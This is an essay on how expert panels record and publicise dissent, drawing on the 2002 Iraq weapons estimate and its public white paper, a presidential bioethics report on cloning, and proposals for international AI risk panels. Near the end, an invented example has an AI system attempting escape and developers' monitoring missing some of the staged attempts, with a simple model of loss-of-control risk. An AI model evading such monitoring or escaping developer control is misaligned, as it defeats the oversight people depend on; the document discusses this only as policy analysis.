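President George W. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his 2003 State of the Union address and attributed it to the British government. That July, reporters asked how he and his national security adviser could have been unaware of the doubts. According to the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), an unnamed official answered, "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document." The official added that Bush had received countless briefings on the subject.

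That explanation fits the uranium objection better than the tubes objection. The National Journal (2006) reported that Bush had been told of Energy and State's dissent about the tubes. UPI (2004) reported that he had also received a one-page summary of the estimate, which the White House and the CIA refused to give to the Senate Intelligence Committee. If the National Journal was right, the dissent reached the most important reader, and he still didn't mention it when he described the tubes to the public. In that case, better placement in the document couldn't have prevented the omission.

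### What the public version left out

The CIA released a white paper on 4 October 2002. Priest (2004), in *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data*, called it the only comprehensive public assessment of Iraq's weapons before the war. The table compares the white paper with the key judgments of the classified estimate.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Energy and INR doubt that they are for centrifuges, and INR gives reasons | "Some" specialists believe they are for conventional weapons |
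| Nuclear programme | Most agencies think Iraq has restarted it, and INR explains why it disagrees | "Most analysts" think Iraq has restarted it |
| Drones | The head of Air Force intelligence doubts that their main purpose is to deliver chemical or biological weapons, because the new one is small | "Most analysts" think one type is probably meant to deliver biological weapons |
| Chemical weapons | "We assess" that Iraq has resumed production | Iraq has resumed production |

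The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the agencies' names, or leaving out a dissent entirely, had given readers an incomplete picture of the debate. Priest's example of a complete omission is the Air Force's objection about drones. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) kept the phrase "most analysts believe", so a careful reader could guess that somebody disagreed, but had no way to tell that it was the Air Force, which had expertise in drones.

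The white paper's passage on the tubes begins by saying that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes could work in centrifuges. The first claim isn't clearly false, since INR did think Saddam was making a limited effort. But it hides INR's main point, that the evidence didn't show a programme on the scale the other agencies described.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, Senate staff asked why phrases like "we assess" had disappeared. Priest reported that the intelligence officer who wrote the paper gave a stylistic reason. He hadn't known whether the agencies or the government as a whole would publish it, so he didn't know who "we" would refer to. The committee pointed out that a 1998 white paper had expressed uncertainty without using "we". His explanation also doesn't explain the missing names,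 and secrecy is a weak explanation for them because the White House released both agencies' objections to the tubes nine months later.

Timing may partly explain the loss of the dissents. Work on the white paper began in May 2002, before Congress requested the estimate, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* describes a draft from July. The white paper therefore looked like a summary of the estimate but began as a separate document. Including the dissents would have meant adding them to an existing text, which takes more effort than keeping them while shortening a report.

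Later documents also omitted INR's doubts about African uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* lists a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration to the UN as one such document.

Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the disagreement over the tubes in February 2003, but Congress had already voted the previous October. The official at the July 2003 briefing still cited Powell's disclosure as proof that the public debate had been "very clear".

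### Who read the full text?

Members of Congress could have read the dissents themselves, but they had little time. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, a speech he gave as the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Rockefeller (2008) recalled that the estimate arrived three days before the Senate expected to vote.

Years later, The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, contacted the 69 sitting senators who had taken part in that vote, along with former senators. *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* found that 22 senators said they had read the whole estimate beforehand, while the offices of 38 said their senators hadn't. So 37% of the senators with a clear answer said they had read it.

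These figures are probably a poor measure of how many senators knew about the dissents. Senators answered from memory, and by then the war was a campaign issue, so some had reasons to slant their answers. A senator could also have learned INR's view from the key judgments alone or from staff. Conversely, someone who hurries through every page of a long document can still miss an objection.

The Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee clearly did notice, because they had both versions. They protested as soon as the white paper came out, and the committee's chairman, Bob Graham, pressed the CIA to release more. Four days later the CIA did so, but the new items Priest lists were about when Saddam might use his weapons and about his alleged links to al-Qaeda, not about the tubes.

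Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman in 2004, said he doubted that Congress would have voted for war if it had known what his committee later found. He meant all the flaws in the intelligence, and the lost dissents were a small part of those. Nobody can test the claim, and senators also had political reasons for their votes, which a better summary wouldn't have changed.

Even a short, prominent text can be misread. A CIA study of the 2007 estimate on Iran describes how the estimate's opening clause, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, shaped the public reaction. Many people took it as an argument against international pressure, although the estimate attributed the halt to that pressure. The drafters had meant to show that diplomacy could work. If readers can miss the explanation of a headline finding, they can easily miss a dissent at the end of a summary.

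### What the inquiries concluded

The Senate Intelligence Committee sided with INR in 2004. Its *Nuclear Conclusions* found that the intelligence didn't support the judgement that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The committee based this conclusion on the evidence the agencies had in 2002, not on the failure to find weapons after the invasion.

However, the dissenters weren't right about everything. The Energy Department was right to doubt the tubes but accepted the wider claim about the nuclear programme. INR's alternative view dealt only with nuclear weapons, and the key judgments contain no INR objection to the claims about chemical and biological weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their judgements on all three kinds of weapon.

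This suggests that printing dissents can lead readers to trust the undisputed claims too much. A careful reader of the key judgments who saw three agencies object only to particular points could reasonably have trusted the rest more, because the agencies had evidently argued and seemed to have reached agreement on chemical and biological weapons. That trust would have been misplaced. The lack of a dissent supports a claim only to the extent that someone on the panel was likely to have had the knowledge and time to object to it.

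The committee's second inquiry compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available when they spoke. Rockefeller said that officials had left out the objections from Energy and INR. A congressional official was more careful, telling the Los Angeles Times (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that the nuclear statements were "substantiated" but "didn't convey the disagreements". Similarly, if a minister accurately quotes a divided panel's majority but doesn't mention the dissent, the audience will assume that the experts agreed.

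The committee adopted the 2008 report by ten votes to five, and four Republicans attached a minority view. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, they complained that the majority had refused to examine statements from the Clinton administration and hadn't let the officials it criticised respond. The report was about officials who left out dissents. When Rockefeller presented it to the Senate, he gave the vote and defended the committee's choice of statements but didn't mention the minority view.

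Rockefeller said the committee's work helped bring about later reforms of the intelligence agencies, though he named no rule about showing dissent. Congress also made more use of public summaries. For the 2010 defence budget, it asked for a report every two years with an unclassified summary, rather than a new estimate on certain countries' nuclear ambitions. Requiring a public summary doesn't by itself ensure that it includes the dissents, as the white paper showed.

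### Does a printed dissent get too much weight?

The usual argument against publicising a dissent is that readers will give a small minority more weight than it deserves. The official at the 2003 briefing argued similarly that INR was only one of six agencies, and that a president who announces a $20 billion tax cut doesn't have to add that one adviser preferred $18 billion.

The tax comparison is weak because an adviser who prefers a smaller cut disagrees about policy, whereas INR disagreed about what Iraq was doing. Counting agencies is also a weak argument, because the minority on the tubes included Energy, which Priest describes as having the government's best experts on nuclear technology. The official's more serious reason for discounting INR was that the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, so he thought policymakers should be wary of reassurance.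 That is a reasonable argument about which mistake would be worse, but it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing that the majority could be wrong.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the effect of undue weight could be. Suppose a panel of 30 estimates the chance that an AI system will cause a serious power cut within five years. The majority of 28 put it at 30%, and two dissenters put it at 3%. A reader who counts every member equally gets

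(28 × 30% + 2 × 3%) ÷ 30 = 28%

A reader who sees two opposing positions and averages them gets 16.5% from the same evidence. If the two dissenters had said 80% instead, averaging across members would give 33%, and averaging the two positions would give 55%. Undue weight therefore helps whichever side dissented, not only people who oppose action on AI. On the EU's expert group, the members who were more worried about long-term risk lost ground.

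Splitting the difference may be sensible too, for example if the two dissenters are the only members who have tested the software that runs the grid. Readers can judge this only if they know how many people dissented, who they were and why they disagreed. The white paper's "some believe" gave none of this information. A reader could have taken "some" to mean a few cranks or nearly half the experts, and had no way to learn that it meant the government's centrifuge specialists.

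Opponents of action do quote dissents, as the American gun lobby quoted James Q. Wilson's. But this doesn't show that the dissents changed anyone's mind, and campaigners who lack an official dissent can usually find an outside expert to quote. Readers can also notice a dissent for good reasons, as they did with Feynman's appendix on the space shuttle.

### Trust in the panel and belief in the risk

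A dissent's effect on trust in a panel is easy to confuse with its effect on belief in the risk. Someone who reads about the two dissenters in the example might think better of the panel for being open, and also lower their estimate of the risk. Researchers would judge this dissent a success if their survey covered only trust, but might judge it harmful if the survey covered only the risk.

The experiments on split court rulings asked whether people accepted a decision, not whether they noticed a dissent or how it affected their trust. A court's decision binds people even if they think the judges reasoned badly, so they can accept it as fair and still believe it is wrong. A report on AI risk isn't binding, and its readers have to decide what they believe. The panel's openness may reassure them about the process without helping them judge whether an estimate of 30% or 3% is closer to the truth.

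Supporters of printed dissents answer the worry about undue weight by arguing that a hidden split does more damage when it comes out. The Iraq case gives this some support. The contrast between the two versions led to protests within days and to a Senate finding that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. Readers who learn that a summary left out one objection have good reason to wonder what else is missing, even from passages that every expert accepted.

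Still, Iraq is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The agencies hid a dissent from the public, but they were also wrong about the weapons, and a war followed. People could have lost trust in them for any of these reasons. If Iraq had turned out to have a large nuclear programme, the omission of INR's paragraphs would probably be a minor embarrassment.

The case gives stronger evidence for a narrower point, that a signed dissent in a full report protects people who read only the summary a little, because a journalist or legislator can compare the two. According to Priest, the white paper's distortions would have been much harder to detect if the classified estimate hadn't existed. The estimate recorded who disagreed and why, so anyone with both texts could see what the white paper left out. The UN panel's statement that its members broadly agree includes no named objections, so outsiders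 would have nothing to check it against if a press officer exaggerated the agreement on loss of control.

To test these claims on AI reports, researchers could give randomly chosen readers different versions of the same page: one with no dissent, one with a vague "some experts disagree", and one that states how many members dissented and why. Another group would read the version without a dissent and learn about the split a week later. The researchers would need to ask each group separately how much they trusted the panel, how likely they thought the harm was, and what they wanted the government to do. They should also include dissenters who think the majority is too relaxed. If all the dissenters were sceptical of the risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether readers were reacting to the disagreement or to the good news.

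## What rules would make a dissent in an AI report count?

The international AI safety report's rule only lets members have their views noted, but a panel's rules can also require reasons, a reply and a mention in the summary. A proposal for the UN's AI panel would have let any government on a council record its dissent in a footnote, and a US report on human cloning printed rival recommendations side by side.

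### A footnote for any government

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) details Oxford's scheme for dissenting footnotes. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would write an annual report, and a council of 40 countries would review it. Any council country could add a dissenting footnote. Changing the text itself would require two thirds of the council, or 27 countries, to agree.

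Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty while objecting to particular paragraphs. They preferred a two-thirds vote to the IPCC's consensus rule because they wanted a report every year. A government that can record its objection also has less reason to delay the others.

The comparison with treaties is loose. A reservation changes what a country has agreed to do, whereas a footnote to a report that binds nobody costs a government almost nothing. The proposal doesn't require governments to give reasons either. Suppose each of the 40 countries has a 5% chance of objecting to a given paragraph, and they decide independently. The chance that the paragraph gets at least one footnote is

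1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Allied governments would often object together, which would lower the figure. But readers could still find footnotes on most pages and have no way to tell a serious dispute from a diplomatic gesture.

Companies and civil society groups would each have an advisory council, which could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous. If a council had 12 members, and each independently had a 90% chance of supporting a footnote, all 12 would support it only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The unanimity rule would stop a single company from cluttering the report, but it would also block a footnote from a small developer that thought its larger competitors were understating a risk. The company footnotes most likely to be added would defend an interest the whole industry shares, such as avoiding the cost of new safety tests.

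Unlike the governments, the experts couldn't record dissent in footnotes. They would have to reach consensus, under a norm of including "all credible positions" in the report. That could work better than footnotes, because a minority view would appear in the main text. But the committee would decide which positions were credible, so a member whose colleagues found her view far-fetched couldn't include it. And if 27 governments rewrote a finding, the experts who wrote it couldn't record an objection. Giving each expert the same right to add footnotes as each government would fix both problems.

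The UN chose a different model, with neither government approval nor footnotes.

### Two recommendations in one summary

The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) gives the minority almost as much room as the majority. President George W. Bush had told the council's 18 members that they need not have "an overriding concern to find consensus". They all wanted to ban cloning to produce children but split over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten recommended banning the latter for four years, and seven wanted to permit it under strict regulation. One member took no position, according to PBS NewsHour's *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002). The seven included James Q. Wilson, who dissented from the firearms report two years later.

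The executive summary prints both recommendations, with the reasons for each and the names of its supporters. The chairman's covering letter to the president describes the minority's position first. The members also wrote two opposing moral cases in the first person, which show the divisions within each camp. Most supporters of the research thought an early embryo had some moral status, while a few thought it had none. In the majority, some believed the research could never be ethical, and others wanted time to set up regulation. In the firearms report, readers could learn of such divisions in the majority only from Joel Horowitz's separate appendix.

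Thirteen members added personal statements. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga rejected most of the report's moral reasoning and suggested that the council should have called the research "lifesaving cloning" instead of "cloning-for-biomedical-research". The council had itself warned that the terms used can affect the answers people reach. Yet all the members, including Gazzaniga, had agreed to own the entire report. He could agree because they were endorsing it as a fair account of the arguments, and he could use his personal statement to say which arguments he thought were bad.

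The summary was still somewhat unbalanced. The opponents of the research wrote second and attacked the supporters' two positions by number, while the supporters had answered only general concerns. A short second round would have been fairer.

The parallel format also had limited influence on how others described the report. According to Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002), the White House cited "the Council's majority recommendation" while urging the Senate to ban all human cloning that year. The majority had asked for only a temporary ban on research. Of the four newspaper headlines Christianity Today listed, only the Washington Post's mentioned two views. Russo's *US council*, in The Scientist, reported the minority's position in the second paragraph, under a headline that ended "no cloning". The same magazine's *Bioethics council still divided* presented the two recommendations as alternatives.

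An AI panel could use this format when it has to choose between two policies and the minority is large. The format would work badly for estimating a probability, because 30 members may hold 30 different views and would have to join one of two sides. It would also give a lone dissenter far too much space.

### Objecting while the scope can still change

Ireland's objections to the interim AI safety report appeared in the finished report, too late to change what it covered. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, point out that the UK government alone had set the report's procedures. By contrast, they write, member states of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, help decide each assessment's objectives, scope and outline.

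An AI panel could do something similar for its own members. The chair would circulate an outline, members would have a month to object, and the chair would publish the objections with an answer before anyone wrote a chapter. The economist on the invented electricity-grid panel could then ask for a chapter on whether the grid should depend on AI agents at all, while there was still time to write it.

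A month is a lot of time to lose on an annual report. Pouget and colleagues also warn that a wider scope gives members more to disagree about, and more chances for a dispute to derail the work. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, raise a subtler problem they call "misidentified dissent", which arises when a group frames its discussion from the outset as a contest between opposing positions. A biologist who signs an objection in the second week may spend the year defending it, even if she only wanted more attention to her own field. The panel could reduce this danger by inviting members to propose questions first and letting them sign a dissent only if the chair turns a question down.

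### Reasons, a reply and a line in the summary

The EU expert group's footnote on long-term risk gave no reasons for the dissent, and a right to state reasons would prevent another like it. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* reports the scholar Pamuk's argument for such a right. Expert advice can't be completely neutral because it needs some value judgements to be useful, and published dissents let the public examine those judgements. An AI panel makes such a judgement whenever it decides how much evidence it needs to call a risk serious.

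Two pages for each disputed finding, with references, would usually be enough. This is well below the National Academies' old limit of 5,000 words, but ten such dissents would still add 20 pages that few people would read. More space also gives an advantage to members with help, since a company's nominee may have a research department to draft a dissent, while an academic has to write one in their spare time. The secretariat could offer every dissenter the same assistance with data and editing.

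A majority reply, like the one the Academies printed in the firearms report, helps readers catch a dissenter's mistakes. But it adds work just before the deadline and gives the majority the last word. Letting the dissenter revise after seeing the reply would remove some of that advantage, provided the panel allowed only one round of revision.

The summary should mention the dissent in one sentence that gives the number of dissenters and the direction of their disagreement. This rule is the easiest to follow and probably the most useful, since so many readers stop at the summary. Mentioning the dissent there could give it too much weight. Stating the number reduces that risk, but a reader may remember the disagreement and forget how many people dissented.

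### Polling the members who stay silent

An anonymous poll lets members disagree without signing a dissent. The secretariat would list the report's ten or so main findings, ask every member how likely each is to be true, and print the spread of answers.

The cloning report from the President's Council on Bioethics shows why a panel should poll its members on each finding separately. The council voted ten to seven for a moratorium, but Elizabeth Blackburn, a biochemist in the minority, wrote in her statement that over half the members had no ethical problem with the research based simply on the embryo's status. If she was right, many readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the vote. Her count came from the public discussions and helped her side, so it may be wrong. A separate poll would have shown how many members held that view.

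A poll would take members about an hour, but the results could mislead. An economist's guess about biological weapons would count as much as a virologist's. Members could state their expertise on each finding, but if only two were virologists, those two members' answers would no longer be anonymous. Anonymity would protect an official who disagreed with her ministry, but also a company's nominee who shaded every answer in the company's favour. Whoever appoints the panel also largely determines the result, so the poll can't substitute for a survey of the field.

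### Coming back to the dispute

A duty to revisit would require the panel to list each earlier dissent in its next edition and explain whether new evidence had favoured either side, so the writers couldn't quietly drop a disputed sentence. But a panel with six dissents a year would have 24 to revisit by its fifth edition, some about systems that nobody used any more. The panel could drop a dissent after two editions unless a member asked to keep it.

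The duty is easier to carry out if dissenters have stated what evidence would change their minds. The law professor Rebecca Dresser came close to doing this in the cloning report. She supported the moratorium but could imagine studies that would justify cloning embryos. She wanted scientists to explain why they couldn't answer their questions in other ways, and suggested that they first study donated embryos and immune rejection in animals. Blackburn answered such arguments by saying that the missing information could come only from the research the moratorium would stop.

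Their disagreement exposes a weakness in the rule, because a member can ask for evidence that nobody is able or allowed to collect. A sceptic about loss of control, for example, might promise to reconsider only after it has happened. The panel should therefore ask dissenters what evidence would change their minds that researchers could safely obtain before the next edition, and it should ask the majority the same question.

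Some members couldn't honestly name a finding that would change their minds. Robert George, another law professor on the council, argued that embryos deserve full moral respect because of the kind of being they are, and no result about treatments would affect that argument. A member in his position should be free to answer "none", so that readers at least know the dispute is about values.

### One dissent, written two ways

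In an invented example, a panel of 24 estimates a 2% chance that within five years a developer will lose control of an AI system for more than a week. A security researcher on the panel puts the chance at 12%. If the report recorded her dissent only in a footnote reading "One member considers this estimate too low," readers would learn that her estimate was higher, but not how much higher or why.

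The full set of rules would add the following.

| Rule | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| Early objection to scope | The outline covered only permanent losses of control, and she persuaded the chair to include any that lasted more than a week |
| Reasons and evidence | In ten exercises where testers staged an escape attempt, the developers' monitoring missed six |
| Majority reply | Newer monitoring missed only two of 20 staged attempts, though staff knew the tests were coming |
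| Mention in the summary | One of the 24 members estimates 12%, because she expects monitoring to fail more often |
| Anonymous poll | 15 members estimate under 5%, five estimate 5% to 10%, and four estimate more than 10% |
| Evidence that would change her mind | Monitoring catches at least 15 of 20 staged attempts that staff don't expect |
| Duty to revisit | The next edition has to report the result |

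Her reasons would also show where the two estimates diverge. Both sides multiply the chance that a system tries to escape, the chance that monitoring misses it and the chance that the developer then needs more than a week to regain control:

Majority: 50% × 10% × 40% = 2%

Dissenter: 50% × 60% × 40% = 12%

They disagree only about monitoring. They agree on two other numbers, which may be untested guesses.

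The proposed test is a good one. If monitoring really catches 90% of attempts, as the majority thinks, it would catch at least 15 of 20 about 99% of the time. If it catches only 40%, it would do so about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose it catches 11. The new miss rate is 45%, and the estimate becomes

50% × 45% × 40% = 9%

Neither side was right, but the dissenter was closer. This assumes that staged attempts resemble real ones, which the panel might dispute next.

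### Members who object in order to delay

Suppose a company's nominee on the same panel claims that 2% is far too high, and that the panel should publish no estimate until it has two more years of data. He may believe this, or he may be saying it because his employer wants to postpone regulation. A government's nominee could have a similar motive, for example if the government wanted its own companies to catch up first.

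In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) looked for a way to identify dissent that impedes science. In one of their examples, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted an IPCC report. They argue that neither a financial interest nor the wish for a particular result is enough to condemn a dissent. Many good scientists want a particular result, and competition for money or credit can encourage a field to try more approaches. Motives are also very hard to prove.

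Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions instead. A dissent is harmful if all of these hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- It protects producers from the cost of a false alarm by exposing the public to more risk.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

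Research can violate a standard by using methods that make harm much harder to detect. For example, some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles oestrogen, used a strain of rat that barely reacts to oestrogen.

The philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann (2012) stress in *Scientific dissent and public policy* that dissent helps expose unjustified assumptions and flawed methods. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, they argue that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed and that the usual remedies could make matters worse. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy.

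Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* contains two specific objections to Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. The first is that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS are working against the interests of drug companies, so the condition about producers does not cover them. This shows only that the conditions are incomplete, and Biddle and Leuschner never claimed to cover every case. The second objection, which is more serious for an AI panel, is that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, since what one group calls a signal the other calls noise.

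On the invented panel, the four conditions would probably allow the company nominee's dissent, because experts have few established standards for estimating loss of control and it would be hard to show that he had violated one. The conditions could never apply to the security researcher, even if her data were terrible, because she is asking for more protection for the public. This exemption is reasonable if false reassurance does much more harm than a false alarm, but unnecessary restrictions can also hurt the public, for instance by delaying a useful medical system.

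A simpler rule would bar members with a financial interest from dissenting. It would stop the company's nominee, but also any employee who wanted to warn that the company's safeguards didn't work.

A more practical test, also from Miller, is whether the researchers set up a study so that one result was very unlikely. In one experiment he describes, almost all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize were dead after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the maize safe. A panel could reject an AI safety test that stopped just before the system usually misbehaved, without deciding what the testers intended.

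Miller also wants to exclude dissents that would distribute risks unfairly, but he admits that this is difficult when the two sides disagree about the risks themselves. He would then follow whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but when the risk is loss of control, the panel is trying to work out which view that is.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* attributes the harm from such dissent to skewed science combined with effective publicity, and treats hidden agendas as secondary. A panel can send a dissent to outside reviewers, but it can't control the publicity. The best it can do is print the majority's reply on the page after the dissent, so that anyone who checks a quotation from the dissent will also find the reply.

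Filtering dissents by motive therefore looks like a mistake, and filtering them by scientific standards works only where the field has such standards. A panel would do better to let every member dissent, require each one to disclose who nominated them and who pays them, and fix the publication date so that no objection can delay the report. A minister who wants to wait could still quote the dissent, but the same report would also contain the evidence against it.

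The rules could help a member who wanted to waste the panel's time. Biddle and Leuschner write that bad dissent impedes research by making scientists afraid to defend their conclusions and by forcing them to answer an endless series of poor objections. In 2005 the US congressman Joe Barton demanded that the climate scientist Michael Mann disclose his funding sources, computer code and research history, among much else, and Mann called the response "a major time sink". The duties to reply and to revisit could have the same effect on a panel. Limiting each member to one dissent per finding, with one reply, would contain the problem, but it would also restrict sincere members with more to say.

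Majorities can delay too. Blackburn warned that if the government paused cloning research until it had new regulations, those regulations might never arrive, and the delay would give opponents the ban they couldn't pass as legislation. The majority recommended the pause, so no filter on dissents would have caught it.
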